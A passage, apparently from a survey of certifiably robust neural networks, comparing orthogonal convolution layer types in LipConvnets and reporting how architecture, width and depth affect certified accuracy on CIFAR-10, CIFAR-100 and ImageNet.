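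The layers may also end up more alike than their formulas suggest. Hu and colleagues note that AOL, CPL and SLL layers needn't be orthogonal at the start but become nearly orthogonal by the end of training. They still differ in accuracy, with SLL near the bottom of the table.

Architecture and training made a much larger difference than the layer type. The best plain SOC LipConvnet reached 61.92% on CIFAR-10 in 2021, and SOC layers reached 78.2% here, a gain of 16 points. The seven layers differ by at most 1.9 points.

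In the 10-layer LipConvnets that Lai and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 without generated images, doubling the initial width from 32 to 64 channels roughly quadrupled the weights but raised certified accuracy only from 34.7% to 35.5% with SOC, from 35.5% to 36.1% with LOT and from 35.4% to 36.7% with BRO. On the same dataset, the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' LOT networks with the added loss term and activation varied by about one point between 5 and 40 layers. Neither width nor depth helps a LipConvnet much on CIFAR-100, which is a small dataset. On 400 ImageNet classes, however, LipNeXt gained 3.3 points when doubling its width from 1,024 to 2,048 channels quadrupled its parameters.
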